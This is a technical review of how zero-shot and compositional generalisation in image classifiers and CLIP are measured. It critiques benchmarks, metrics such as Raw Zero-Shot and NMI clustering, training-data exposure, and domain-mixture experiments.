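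Even a test that excludes all earlier exposure may not require a model to combine features. Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019), in *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects*, found this problem in the standard large-scale benchmark, where models train on 1,000 ImageNet classes and are tested on classes from the other 20,845. Most methods take their side information from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that appear near it in text. In the most widely used test, each of the 1,589 unseen classes is directly above or below a seen class in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific.

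Some flaws in this benchmark make scores too low. The test classes include both "raptor" and "cathartid", a kind of raptor, and a model gets no credit for labelling a cathartid as a raptor. One strong method scored 21.8%, but its true accuracy was between 27.8% and 40.4%. The range is wide because nobody knows which images labelled "raptor" show cathartids. When seen classes were also allowed as answers, a simple linear method scored 1.9%, but its true accuracy was between 16.0% and 41.1%.

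The side information was also poor. A third of the class names occur fewer than 50 times in Wikipedia, too few for a good embedding. "Cairn" names both a pile of stones and a breed of dog, so the two share one description. Across test sets of 100 classes each, the linear method's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how common the class names were. The features came from the same network each time, so much of this variation probably comes from the descriptions. However, rare names may also belong to things that are harder to tell apart.

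A network can also score well without features that distinguish the unseen classes from similar seen ones. Suppose the seen classes are horses and television sets, and the unseen ones are zebras and laptops. An ordinary classifier will call most zebras horses and most laptops televisions, so renaming its two outputs solves the task without any feature for stripes. Hascoet and colleagues applied this trick to the benchmark by giving each unseen class the description of its nearest seen class. It scored 20.3%, compared with 9.3% for the best method based on word embeddings alone. Of the two methods that also used the WordNet hierarchy, only one scored higher than the trick, with 26.6%.

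To predict when the shortcut will work, they compute a ratio for each unseen class $c$:

$$r(c) = \frac{\text{distance from } c \text{ to the nearest seen class}}{\text{distance from } c \text{ to the nearest other unseen class}}$$

Distance is the number of steps between two classes in the hierarchy. In the example, a zebra is two steps from a horse and four from a laptop, so $r$ = 0.5. The average $r$ for the standard test was 0.55. Hascoet and colleagues built a new test from 500 classes with high ratios, leaving out rare names and ambiguous images. The shortcut's accuracy fell to 1.2%, while the other methods scored between 9.6% and 14.1%. Guessing would give 0.2%.

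They take this as a sign that methods based on word embeddings can combine visual features. A weaker possible explanation is that resemblance to several seen classes accounts for much of the score, as it could in the test by Ozeki and Okatani. CONSE, which scored 10.7% on the new test, uses only the probabilities that an image belongs to each seen class. It averages the word embeddings of the likeliest classes and picks the unseen class whose embedding is closest to that average. If a zebra image were rated 60% horse and 30% tiger, the average would lie between the embeddings of those two classes. The new benchmark rules out reliance on a single neighbouring class, but not on a mixture of them.

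### Changing the split and the attributes

In *Generalizability and robustness evaluation of attribute-based zero-shot learning*, Rossi, Fiorentino and colleagues (2024) kept the network's features fixed and varied almost everything else. They tested three methods that generate artificial features for unseen classes from their attribute lists, then train an ordinary classifier on those features. The figures below are for one of these methods, CLSWGAN, with only unseen classes allowed as answers.

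| Condition | Animals | Birds (CUB) | Scenes (SUN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard split, all attributes | 68.2% | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| Train on the most typical classes, test on the outliers | 50.8% | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| Train on the outliers, test on the most typical classes | 42.2% | 52.0% | 36.2% |
| Keep about a quarter of the attributes | 66.5% | 43.3% | 37.4% |
| Compress all attributes into the same smaller number of values | 68.3% | 54.7% | 56.4% |

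"Typical" here means close to the other classes in attribute values. Choosing different unseen animals lowered the score by up to 26 points with no change to the network. Accuracy on the animals also varied about two to ten times as much across random splits as across repeated runs on one split, depending on the method. These estimates rest on only six runs each, but they suggest that a lead of two or three points on a single split means little.

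CLSWGAN did almost as well on the animals with only 20 of the 85 attributes, because it takes few attributes to tell ten animals apart. A high score on this dataset is therefore poor evidence that a network represents any particular attribute. Birds and scenes required more detail, but compressing the whole list preserved most of the accuracy on them, so many of the attributes must be largely redundant.

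Random splits tended to give higher scores than the standard split, which Rossi and colleagues attribute to the standard split being less varied. For the animals, a simpler explanation may be that the network supplying the features had already trained on some of those in the random test sets. That network was trained on ImageNet, and the standard split deliberately excludes ImageNet's animals from the test. A random split has no such restriction, so its test animals will usually include some from ImageNet.

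Their absolute scores are probably also a little high, because they report the point in training with the best harmonic mean, and finding that point requires the labels of the unseen test images. Xian and colleagues had warned against tuning on test classes for this reason.

### Counting concepts in web data

An overlap of six animals seems small compared with the possible overlap in the training data of models such as CLIP. CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained on captioned web images to produce similar activations for matching images and captions. To classify a photograph, a user supplies phrases such as "a photo of a zebra" and picks the one whose activations are closest to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot because nobody trained the model on a labelled list of classes. But a caption that mentions a zebra works much like a label, and no one can read hundreds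 of millions of captions to check which classes are new.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted the captions and images automatically. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets and searched for each in training sets of 3 million to 400 million image–caption pairs:

1. Search an index of all the captions for the words that name the concept.
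2. Run an image-tagging model to find the images that show it.
3. Count the pairs that appear in both lists.

The third step matters because captions often don't describe their images. In one training set, the image and caption had no concept in common in 36% of pairs.

Across 17 classification datasets, the accuracy of CLIP models on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its count $f$:

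$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

If $b$ were 8 points, each tenfold increase in the number of examples would add 8 points of accuracy, whether from 100 to 1,000 or from 100,000 to 1,000,000.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data are more likely to include near-copies of their test images. They removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million and examined models trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the relationship between accuracy and concept frequency remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs.

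Many rare concepts, such as "wormsnake" and "tropical kingbird", are species that would be hard to recognise however often they appeared in the training data. The same concepts tend to be rare in all ordinary web datasets, so comparing those datasets cannot separate rarity from difficulty. The synthetic dataset was built with a different mix of concepts, which makes it less likely that difficulty explains the whole trend.

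The researchers also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, although the gap was narrower for larger models.

These results undermine CLIP's scores as evidence of transfer to unseen classes, since most of the classes were probably in the training data. But they don't show that CLIP can't transfer. The trend describes how accuracy varies with the number of training examples of a concept, and removing similar images left other examples of the same concepts in place.

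Newer audits apply the counting method to combinations. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tests CLIP on synthetic images that each show an ImageNet object together with something else. CLIP's accuracy on the object had a correlation of 0.99 with how much more often the two words share a caption than they would by chance, and the gap in accuracy was 18%. A correlation that high must describe averages over groups of images, because the model gets any single image either right or wrong. Still, it suggests that recognition of an object depends on what it appeared with in training. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) instead uses the counts to select photographs whose objects never occur together in the training set, which is a practical way to establish that at least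 the combination is new.

Captions name attributes less reliably than objects, which makes zero-shot scores for attributes harder to interpret. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025), two CLIP models trained on 400 million pairs generally did better on groups of concepts that captions mention often, and texture was among the weaker groups. A low score for "striped" could mean that the image network lacks a feature for stripes, or that it has one but the text network never learned to connect it with the word. A linear probe on the image network could tell these cases apart.

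### Controls for features, descriptions and exposure

A researcher can measure what the learned features contribute by changing the network and keeping everything else the same. The most basic comparison is with an untrained network that has the same architecture but random weights. Any accuracy it reaches comes from the architecture, the raw pixels and the descriptions. This need not be zero, since random weights can preserve a good deal of colour information. The from-scratch experiments of Sylvain and colleagues are close to this control because they vary the training objective while holding the data and descriptions fixed. However, they don't include an untrained network, and their lowest scores come from autoencoders, which had still learned something.

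An obvious control for side information is to shuffle the descriptions among the unseen classes, but the average score after shuffling is the same however good or bad the features are. The model still picks the same description for each image, and with $n$ unseen classes, the chance that this description now belongs to the correct class is $1/n$. For ten animals, the average over many shuffles must therefore be 10%, and a different result would point to a mistake in the test. The spread between shuffles is more useful because it shows how much luck can raise a score when there are few classes. With ten classes, a model that is perfect with the true descriptions would still score 30% or more on about one shuffle in twelve.

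Controls that damage only part of the description are more informative. Hascoet and colleagues reduced each description to the identity of the nearest seen class, and Rossi and colleagues removed attributes. To test a claim about stripes, a researcher could shuffle only the "stripes" values among all the classes, retrain the zero-shot method and check whether accuracy falls on striped animals in particular. Sylvain and colleagues used random attributes as a baseline for their compositionality measure, but not for zero-shot accuracy. Some other tests avoid the problem by using no descriptions.

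Measuring the effect of earlier exposure requires changing the training data. Xian and colleagues changed the test classes instead, which also changed the difficulty of the test. Udandarao and colleagues removed similar images, and other researchers have retrained CLIP on filtered data, but neither step necessarily removes a whole class. A cleaner experiment would train two networks on ImageNet, one without the six overlapping animals and the other without an equal number of images from unrelated classes, then test both on the same ten animals with the same descriptions. Removing images from both training sets would keep them the same size.

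## Leaving classes out and using no descriptions

When a test uses no descriptions, none of the score can come from them. However, a model cannot name an unseen class without side information, so researchers have to measure something other than accuracy. Two research groups have trained networks with some classes left out and then examined how the networks respond to those classes, one in the networks' outputs and the other in the activations of their layers.

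### Raw Zero-Shot

Vargas, Kotyan and Matsuki (2019), in *Representation Quality Explains Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a test called Raw Zero-Shot. Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas (2022), in *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences*, later applied it to more networks and datasets. The test has three steps:

1. Remove every image of one class from a dataset with $N$ classes, and train a classifier on the other $N-1$.
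2. Run the classifier on the images of the missing class and record its $N-1$ outputs for each image.
3. Repeat with a different class missing each time, and average the results over all $N$ classes.

This method assumes that a network with general features will represent a new class as a consistent mixture of familiar ones. In one example, a classifier that never trained on giant pandas gives one scores of 60% bear, because of its body shape, and 39% zebra, because of its pattern.

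There is independent evidence that outputs carry this sort of information. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (Lu, 2015) looked for statistically independent components in the outputs of an ImageNet classifier and found that classes that look alike tend to share them. In the component where "zebra" had the largest weight, the next largest weights belonged to "tiger", "triceratops", "prairie chicken" and "warthog", in that order. The network had trained on all of these classes, so this is not transfer, but it shows that the small outputs are more than noise.

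Kotyan and colleagues compute two numbers from the outputs, and lower is better for both. They call one the Davies–Bouldin metric. It measures how far the outputs for the missing class spread around their average $G$:

$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert z_j - G \rVert^2}$$

Here $z_j$ is the list of outputs for image $j$, and $n$ is the number of images. The other number, the amalgam metric, compares the mixture with an estimate of what it should be. The estimate comes from a reference classifier that trained on all $N$ classes. For each image, they drop its output for the true class and rescale the remaining outputs to add up to 1, which gives a list $z'_j$. The score is

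$$\text{mixture score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left\lVert \sum_{j=1}^{n} z'_j - \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j \right\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. Suppose that a classifier trained on bears, zebras and birds gives these outputs for three photographs of pandas:

| Photograph | Bear | Zebra | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
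| Average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The squared distances from the average are 0, 0.02 and 0.02, so the spread is √(0.04 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.12. If the reference classifier outputs 0.90 for panda, 0.06 for bear, 0.03 for zebra and 0.01 for bird on every photograph, dropping "panda" and rescaling gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Over three photographs, the reference totals are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, against 1.8, 1.2 and 0 for the other classifier. The absolute differences add up to 0.6, and dividing by the three remaining classes gives a mixture score of 0.2.

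Kotyan and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images with ten classes and 6,000 images in each:

| Network | Spread | Mixture score |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 0.43 | 97 |
| LeNet | 0.54 | 116 |
| WideResNet | 0.58 | 417 |
| VGG | 0.61 | 271 |
| DenseNet | 0.61 | 315 |
| NIN | 0.63 | 186 |
| AllConv | 0.64 | 150 |
| ResNet | 0.64 | 234 |

CapsNet, which arranges its units in small groups and routes signals between them according to the input, has the best score on both measures. LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, comes second. Kotyan and colleagues conclude that CapsNet's features transfer best and that a deeper network does not necessarily have more transferable features.

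### Tight outputs without general features

A classifier that gives the same output for every image has a spread of zero, the best possible score, even if it has learned nothing. The Davies–Bouldin index, from which the metric takes its name, would not give this classifier the best score, because it divides the spread within clusters by the distance between them. Raw Zero-Shot has only one cluster, so there is no distance to divide by and its metric uses the spread alone.

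A trained network can exploit the same weakness in a milder way. For example, if CIFAR-10's trucks are left out of training but its cars are kept, a network that takes the shortcut described by Hascoet and colleagues confidently classifies every truck as a car, so its spread is near zero.

The spread also depends on how confident a network is. If it always gives one class a probability of 1, and class $i$ receives a fraction $p_i$ of the images, the formula becomes

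$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}$$

A network that labels 71% of the images "cat" and 29% "dog" with complete confidence therefore has a spread of 0.64, the same as ResNet's average. If it instead gave every image a probability of 0.71 for cat and 0.29 for dog, its spread would be zero.

Confidence can change without any change in the features. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with a formula that includes a "temperature", and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. In an example from Lu, raising it from 1 to 3 changes an output of 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat to 0.66 and 0.32. A high enough temperature makes all the outputs nearly equal and brings the spread close to zero, without changing how any unit in the layers below responds.

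This may partly explain LeNet's good result, since a small, less accurate network is usually less confident. A fairer comparison would first adjust each network's temperature so that all were equally confident on the seen classes. It would also include an untrained network, whose outputs often barely change from image to image. If that network scored better than CapsNet, a low spread could hardly be a sign of learned features.

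CapsNet's score is uncertain. Kotyan and colleagues give its spread as 0.43 in one table and 0.10 in another, and the 2019 paper gives 0.23. Differences in how the outputs were scaled may explain this. In the original CapsNet design, each class output is a separate number between 0 and 1, and the outputs need not add up to 1. Halving them all would halve the spread.

### Mixture scores and confidence

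The mixture score has a different problem with confidence. Both papers define the reference outputs as normalised, but some of the results look as if normalisation was skipped. In a 2020 revision of the preprint, Vargas and colleagues report CIFAR-10 scores between 386 and 660, most of them just under 6,000 ÷ 9, or about 667.

Without rescaling, a confident reference classifier should produce that value. The $n$ output lists of the classifier under test add up to $n$. If the reference classifier gives nearly all its probability to the true class, dropping that class leaves almost nothing, so the difference between the totals is close to $n$ and the score is close to $n/(N-1)$. In the panda example, where this limit is 3 ÷ 3 = 1, the score is 0.92 without rescaling and 0.2 with it. If the reference classifier's confidence in "panda" rises from 0.90 to 0.99, with the rest divided in the same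 proportions, the score without rescaling rises to 0.99 and the rescaled score stays at 0.2.

Two other results from the preprint fit this explanation. For each network, Vargas and colleagues correlated the mixture scores of the ten classes with the confidence each class lost under attack. For two strong attacks, the correlation was between 0.91 and 1.00 on every CIFAR-10 network. On most of the networks, these attacks removed nearly all confidence in the true class, so the amount lost was close to the confidence before the attack.

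The other sign comes from label smoothing, a training method that makes networks less confident by setting targets slightly below 100%. It improves the mixture score in the preprint but worsens it for all eight networks in the journal version, where ResNet's score rises from 234 to 593.

The journal's CIFAR-10 scores, between 97 and 417 for ordinary networks, are therefore probably based on rescaled outputs. If so, ResNet's score corresponds to moving about 18% of the probability from some classes to others, compared with 7% for CapsNet and 31% for WideResNet. The scores for the two other datasets did not change between the versions and lie between 86% and 90% of their limits, so they may still reflect confidence.

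Even with rescaling, a low mixture score is weak evidence of general features. It means that removing a class from training hardly changes which other classes its images resemble, which could happen because both networks associate blue backgrounds with ships and aeroplanes. The score also compares only totals, so a network that classifies half the pandas as bears and half as zebras gets the same score as one that outputs an even mixture of bear and zebra for every panda.

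### The link to adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Kotyan and colleagues argue that networks with more transferable features resist such attacks better. For 12 networks and five attacks, they correlated each class's score with how much the attack changed that class's images. A large change suggests that the class is hard to attack, at least when the attack searches for the smallest change that works.

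All 60 correlations for the spread were negative, which fits the argument because tighter classes tended to need larger changes. But each correlation rests on only ten classes, and 11 of the 60 had a p-value below 0.05. Two of the attacks also gave nearly identical results, so the 60 correlations are not independent.

For the mixture score, 36 correlations had a p-value below 0.05, and all 36 were positive, meaning that classes with worse mixture scores were harder to attack. This is the opposite of what the argument predicts, but it makes sense if the scores measure confidence, since a larger change may be needed to overturn a more confident answer. The journal version has new CIFAR-10 scores but prints the same correlations as the preprint, so the correlations probably still describe the old scores.

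Adversarial training, which defends a network against attacks by adding attacked images to the training data, lowered ResNet's spread from 0.63 to 0.43. Label smoothing, another defense, lowered it to 0.52. Kotyan and colleagues interpret this as better transfer, but lower confidence could have produced at least part of the decrease.

### Clustering unseen classes in each layer

Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification*, work with the activations in a network's layers. They start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, train them further on 15 classes, and hold out five others. Their method has three steps:

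1. Run the network on images of the five unseen classes and record the activations in every layer.
2. In each layer separately, sort the images into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points lying close together. It does not use the class labels.
3. Measure how well the clusters match the true classes.

The result for layer $i$ is $g_i$, and the network's generalisation index $g$ is the highest value in any layer. The measure of agreement is normalised mutual information, or NMI:

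$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2I}{E_{\text{classes}} + E_{\text{clusters}}}$$

$I$ is the number of bits that an image's cluster reveals about its class. The two $E$ terms are entropies, which measure the bits needed to specify an image's class or its cluster. NMI is 1 if the clusters match the classes exactly and 0 if they carry no information about them.

Consider four photographs of roses and four of tulips. One cluster contains three roses and a tulip, and the other contains a rose and three tulips. Both entropies are 1 bit, since each grouping has two equal halves. The information is

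$$I = 2 \times \tfrac{3}{8}\log_2\tfrac{3/8}{1/4} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2\tfrac{1/8}{1/4} \approx 0.439 - 0.25 = 0.19$$

so the NMI is also 0.19, even though three quarters of the photographs are in the right cluster. NMI values look low to anyone used to accuracy.

Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024), in *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, tested six networks on two datasets. The first contains Chinese characters by 20 calligraphers, and the network has to identify the calligrapher. The second contains small photographs from 20 classes of CIFAR-100, and its unseen classes are sunflowers, tulips, orchids, poppies and roses. Dyballa et al. chose these flowers because they found no flower species among the ImageNet classes used for pretraining, but one of those classes, the yellow lady's slipper, is an orchid.

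They also trained linear probes on the unseen classes. Each probe learned from 500 labelled images and classified 360 others. The table gives the best layer's result for each measure.

| Network | Photographs, clustering, seen | Photographs, clustering, unseen | Photographs, probe, unseen | Calligraphy, clustering, unseen | Calligraphy, probe, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
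| PoolFormer | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| PViT | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CvT | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Swin | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.93 |

All six networks identified the seen classes with 92% to 97% accuracy on the photographs and 98% to 99% on the calligraphy. Swin and ConvNeXt V2 both reached 95% on the photographs but differed widely in how well they separated the flowers. During training, accuracy on the seen classes generally rose, while $g$ on the unseen ones often levelled off and in most networks fell at least once. High accuracy on the seen classes is thus a poor guide to how well a network separates unseen ones.

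### Differences between layers

The best layer for unseen classes depended on the network. ViT did best in the first third of its layers, Swin did best at the end, and PViT and PoolFormer did best in between. For a given network, performance changed across layers in a similar way on flowers and calligraphy, so Dyballa and colleagues attribute the pattern to the architecture.

Neural collapse may explain why the last layers are often not the best, although Swin does not fit this account. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes neural collapse as a tendency of trained classifiers to gather all images of a class around a single point. It also discusses the "tunnel effect" hypothesis that this compression in deep layers makes it harder to generalise to new kinds of data. A layer that reduces each seen class to a point may have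 discarded the variation that distinguishes a rose from a tulip.

Earlier layers can also help with new domains. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compares probes on different layers using Waterbirds, a dataset in which some birds do not appear against their usual background. Without any training examples from the new conditions, a probe on the last layer before the output was 79.4% accurate on the worst-affected group, and a probe one layer earlier was 86.7% accurate. With a few such examples, the two were nearly equal, at 93.9% and 94.0%. So the last layer still contained the necessary information, but a probe trained only on the old conditions did not use it.

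Dyballa and colleagues pick the best layer using the labels of the unseen classes. As with Ozeki and Okatani's search for the best unit, this makes the result slightly too high, especially in networks with many layers.

### Why clustering and linear probes disagree

On the photographs, the clustering scores for unseen classes range from 0.04 to 0.26, and the probes score 0.67 to 0.90. Part of this gap arises because clustering is measured by NMI and the probes by accuracy. With five equally common classes and evenly distributed errors, an NMI of 0.04 corresponds to about 36% of images in the right cluster, and 0.26 to about 62%, compared with 20% for guessing. After this conversion, ViT scores about 62% with clustering and 90% with a probe, and Swin scores about 36% and 67%, so a large gap remains.

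The rest comes from what the two methods do with a layer. Take a layer with two units, one that responds to the brightness of the background and one that responds slightly more to tulips than to roses:

| Photograph | Unit 1 (brightness) | Unit 2 (flower) |
|---|---|---|
| Rose on a dark background | 0 | 0 |
| Rose on a bright background | 10 | 0 |
| Tulip on a dark background | 0 | 1 |
| Tulip on a bright background | 10 | 1 |

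K-means puts the two dark photographs in one cluster and the two bright ones in the other, because brightness accounts for most of the distance between points. Each cluster contains a rose and a tulip, so the NMI is 0. A linear probe can put all its weight on unit 2 and classify every photograph correctly.

With clustering, a class therefore counts as abstracted only if its difference from other classes is among the largest in the layer, whereas with a probe it counts if labelled examples can reveal a difference along some direction, however small. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes that a probe can divide data by class even when the points are spread evenly, with no clusters. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) adds that classes which a straight boundary separates perfectly can still be intermingled by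 other geometric measures, and vice versa.

The better measure depends on the intended use. A low $g$ is a failure if the goal is to group unlabelled images into new categories, but it may not matter for learning a new class from a few examples. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) links few-shot success to classes being compact only along the directions that distinguish them, so variation in brightness would do no harm. Zero-shot methods such as ALE resemble the probe in learning which directions to use, but they learn them only from seen classes, so they lack the information that a probe gets from 500 labelled flowers.

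The two measures often agree on which networks are better, and on the photographs they rank all six in the same order. *Scaling Up Deep Clustering Methods Beyond ImageNet-1K* (2024) finds that probe accuracy and several measures of clustering are almost perfectly related across different sets of ImageNet classes, using one network's features. In *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress* (2024), clusters matched the true classes better as probe accuracy rose during training, though not consistently for every method and architecture. The measures disagree on the calligraphy, where ConvNeXt V2 has the worst clustering score but one of the better probe scores. The probes there all score between 93% and 97% on only 360 test images, so most of the differences between their scores could be due to chance.

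Neither measure can identify a "stripe" unit. If the activations in a layer were rotated so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones, the distances between images would stay the same, so k-means would find the same clusters. Adjusting a linear probe's weights could compensate for the rotation. Both scores in the example above would stay the same, even though no unit would respond to the flower alone any more.

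### What five unseen classes can support

All five unseen classes in the photographs are flowers, which resemble one another more than the classes of a typical dataset do. This makes the comparison with the 15 seen classes unfair, because some of the drop from 0.71–0.84 to 0.26 or less may occur because small pictures of flowers are hard to tell apart. Training new networks with the flowers as seen classes and five other classes held out would show how much of the drop is due to the flowers.

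Other networks have separated unfamiliar flowers much better. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) clusters networks' activations on datasets they were not trained on. On a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, ResNet-50 networks trained in several ways scored between 61 and 73 out of 100, while one with random weights scored 12. So training on ImageNet can produce features that distinguish flowers. The low values of $g$ may be due to the small CIFAR-100 images, or to the extra training on 15 other classes, which could have damaged the networks' earlier features. Measuring $g$ before and after this extra training would distinguish these explanations.

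Dyballa and colleagues trained each network three times with the same five classes held out, so the variation between runs does not include the effect of choosing different classes, which was large in the tests by Rossi and colleagues. Repeating the experiment with even ten of the 15,504 possible sets of five calligraphers from the 20 would show more reliably whether PoolFormer separates new artists better than ViT.

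Chance agreement is a smaller worry, because with 2,500 images in five classes, random clusters would have an average NMI of only about 0.002. But Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, show that NMI has biases that can change the apparent ranking of algorithms. These biases matter less when comparing groupings of the unseen classes, which all have five clusters, than when comparing those groupings with the 15 clusters of the seen classes.

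The third measure, based on nearest neighbours, shows how easily the number of classes and images can distort comparisons between seen and unseen classes. For each image, it takes the $k$ closest images and computes the fraction that belong to the same class. On the photographs, every network scored higher on unseen classes (0.24 to 0.36) than on seen ones (0.13 to 0.20), the reverse of the pattern in the other two measures. But random neighbours would also score higher on the five unseen classes (0.20) than on the 15 seen ones (0.07). Four networks scored exactly 0.20 on the seen classes, which looks like a ceiling. No network could have scored higher if $k$ was 500 and each seen class had only 100 test images.

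*Real-time event-level zero-shot learning at 150 ns* (2026) uses many more classes and compares seen and unseen ones more evenly. It tests a particle physics network on 25 seen and 28 unseen types of particle collision, with 500 labelled reference examples and 500 test examples of each type. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified 20.6% of the seen types and 18.2% of the unseen ones, each about five times chance. Many of the unseen types have close relatives among the seen ones, such as Higgs bosons that decay into different pairs of particles. However, the classifier had to tell the unseen types apart from one another, so resemblance to a seen type would not have been enough when several unseen types shared the same relative.

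## Training on chosen mixtures of domains and factors

The networks that Dyballa and colleagues tested had trained on ImageNet before the flowers were held out, so it is unclear what they had already learned about flowers. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network from scratch on a mixture of images they choose. They can leave out one combination, such as sketches of lions, but keep photographs of lions and sketches of other things. The network still learns the class "lion" from photographs, so this tests transfer to new domains and new combinations.

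### How CLIP classifies an image

Much of this work uses CLIP, whose image and text networks learn to give matching images and captions similar activations. CLIP scales each vector of activations, called an embedding, to length 1, so the dot product of two embeddings measures their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. Each training step compares every image in a batch with every caption, raising the similarity of matching pairs and lowering that of mismatched ones. A batch of 1,024 matching pairs also gives about a million mismatched ones.

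For classification, each class name can go into several templates, such as "a photo of a lion" and "a sketch of a lion". The text network embeds these phrases, and their average $\bar g_c$ gives a row of weights for the class:

$$w_c = \frac{\bar g_c}{\lVert \bar g_c \rVert}, \qquad s_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the embedding of the image. The score has the same form as in an ordinary classifier, but the weights come from the name of the class.

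### Four training mixtures and one test set

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on captioned photographs and on images from DomainNet. DomainNet has 345 classes in six domains: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and rough doodles ("quickdraw"). The researchers picked 15 classes, including lion, banana, saxophone and traffic light, and tested every model on images of these classes in one domain. The models could answer with any of the 345 classes, so guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time.

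When sketches were the test domain, the four training mixtures were:

- **Natural images only:** photographs of all the classes.
- **Other domains added:** photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles of all the classes, but no sketches.
- **Some sketches, low diversity:** photographs of all the classes, and sketches of the 330 classes outside the test.
- **Some sketches, high diversity:** all six domains, with only the sketches of the 15 test classes missing.

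The second mixture tests domain generalisation, which is transfer to a domain absent from training. The last two test compositional generalisation, which is transfer to new combinations of familiar classes and domains. The mixtures had similar total numbers of training images, so a model could not gain from a new domain just by training on more data.

Kempf and colleagues report these average accuracies over three training runs:

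| Training mixture | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 test classes |
|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
| Other domains added | 30.1% |
| Some sketches, low diversity | 19.2% |
| Some sketches, high diversity | 28.1% |
| High diversity, with sketches only of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| High diversity, with sketches of the 15 test classes as well | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, even though the model had trained on no DomainNet sketches. The last row is an upper bound, since that model trained on sketches of the test classes. The bound depends on the mixture, and was 50.3% when the training data contained only photographs and sketches, probably because the fixed amount of training data then had room for more sketches.

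To find out which domains helped, Kempf and colleagues added them one at a time to the low-diversity mixture. Clip art and paintings improved accuracy on sketches the most, while infographics and doodles made little difference or slightly reduced it. When clip art was the test domain, sketches helped most. Adding other domains did not improve accuracy on paintings (34.1% without them, 33.8% with them), perhaps because many paintings already look like photographs. Diversity seems to help when the added domains share something with the test domain that photographs lack.

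This effect does not require captions. An ordinary classifier trained on class labels also improved as the number of domains grew, though it was less accurate than CLIP throughout.

### Why some sketches can be worse than none

In these experiments, training on sketches of 330 other classes made no clear difference to recognizing sketches of lions, although one would expect it to help. The results were slightly lower than without any sketches. With clip art as the test domain, the low-diversity mixture did clearly worse than photographs alone, at 17.1% against 20.3%.

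Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to assign anything drawn as a sketch to one of the 330 classes, because every training sketch belongs to one of them and the assumption reduces training errors. The model would then give a sketch of a lion too high a score for "tiger" or "dog". To test this, they replaced the training sketches with ones from another dataset, using only classes that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% in the low-diversity mixture and from 28.1% to 36.9% in the high-diversity one.

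The replacement may not stop the model from learning the shortcut. The model could still associate sketches with the classes it was trained on, but it can no longer give those classes as wrong answers. The features for lions might therefore be equally good in both models. The same ambiguity arose in generalised zero-shot learning, where ALE lost most of its accuracy when both seen and unseen animals were permitted answers, although its features had not changed. Testing each model with only the 15 classes as permitted answers would help separate an improvement in the features from the effect of removing wrong answers.

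The harm from partial exposure is also less consistent than the gain from diversity. When the photographs came from CC12M, a set of about 10 million captioned web images, the high-diversity mixture scored 51.7% with some sketches and 51.2% without them. With BLIP, a related model that starts from pretrained networks, it scored 61.2% with some sketches and 58.6% without them. Kempf and colleagues attribute the CC12M result to the many sketches and clip art images already in that dataset, which would weaken the link between sketches and the 330 classes.

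### The failure on doodles

Transfer to doodles almost completely failed. The model trained on the high-diversity mixture with some doodles correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes whose doodles it had trained on, but only 1.7% from the other classes. A model that trained on doodles of the 15 test classes reached 51.5% on them, so these doodles are not unusually hard to recognise.

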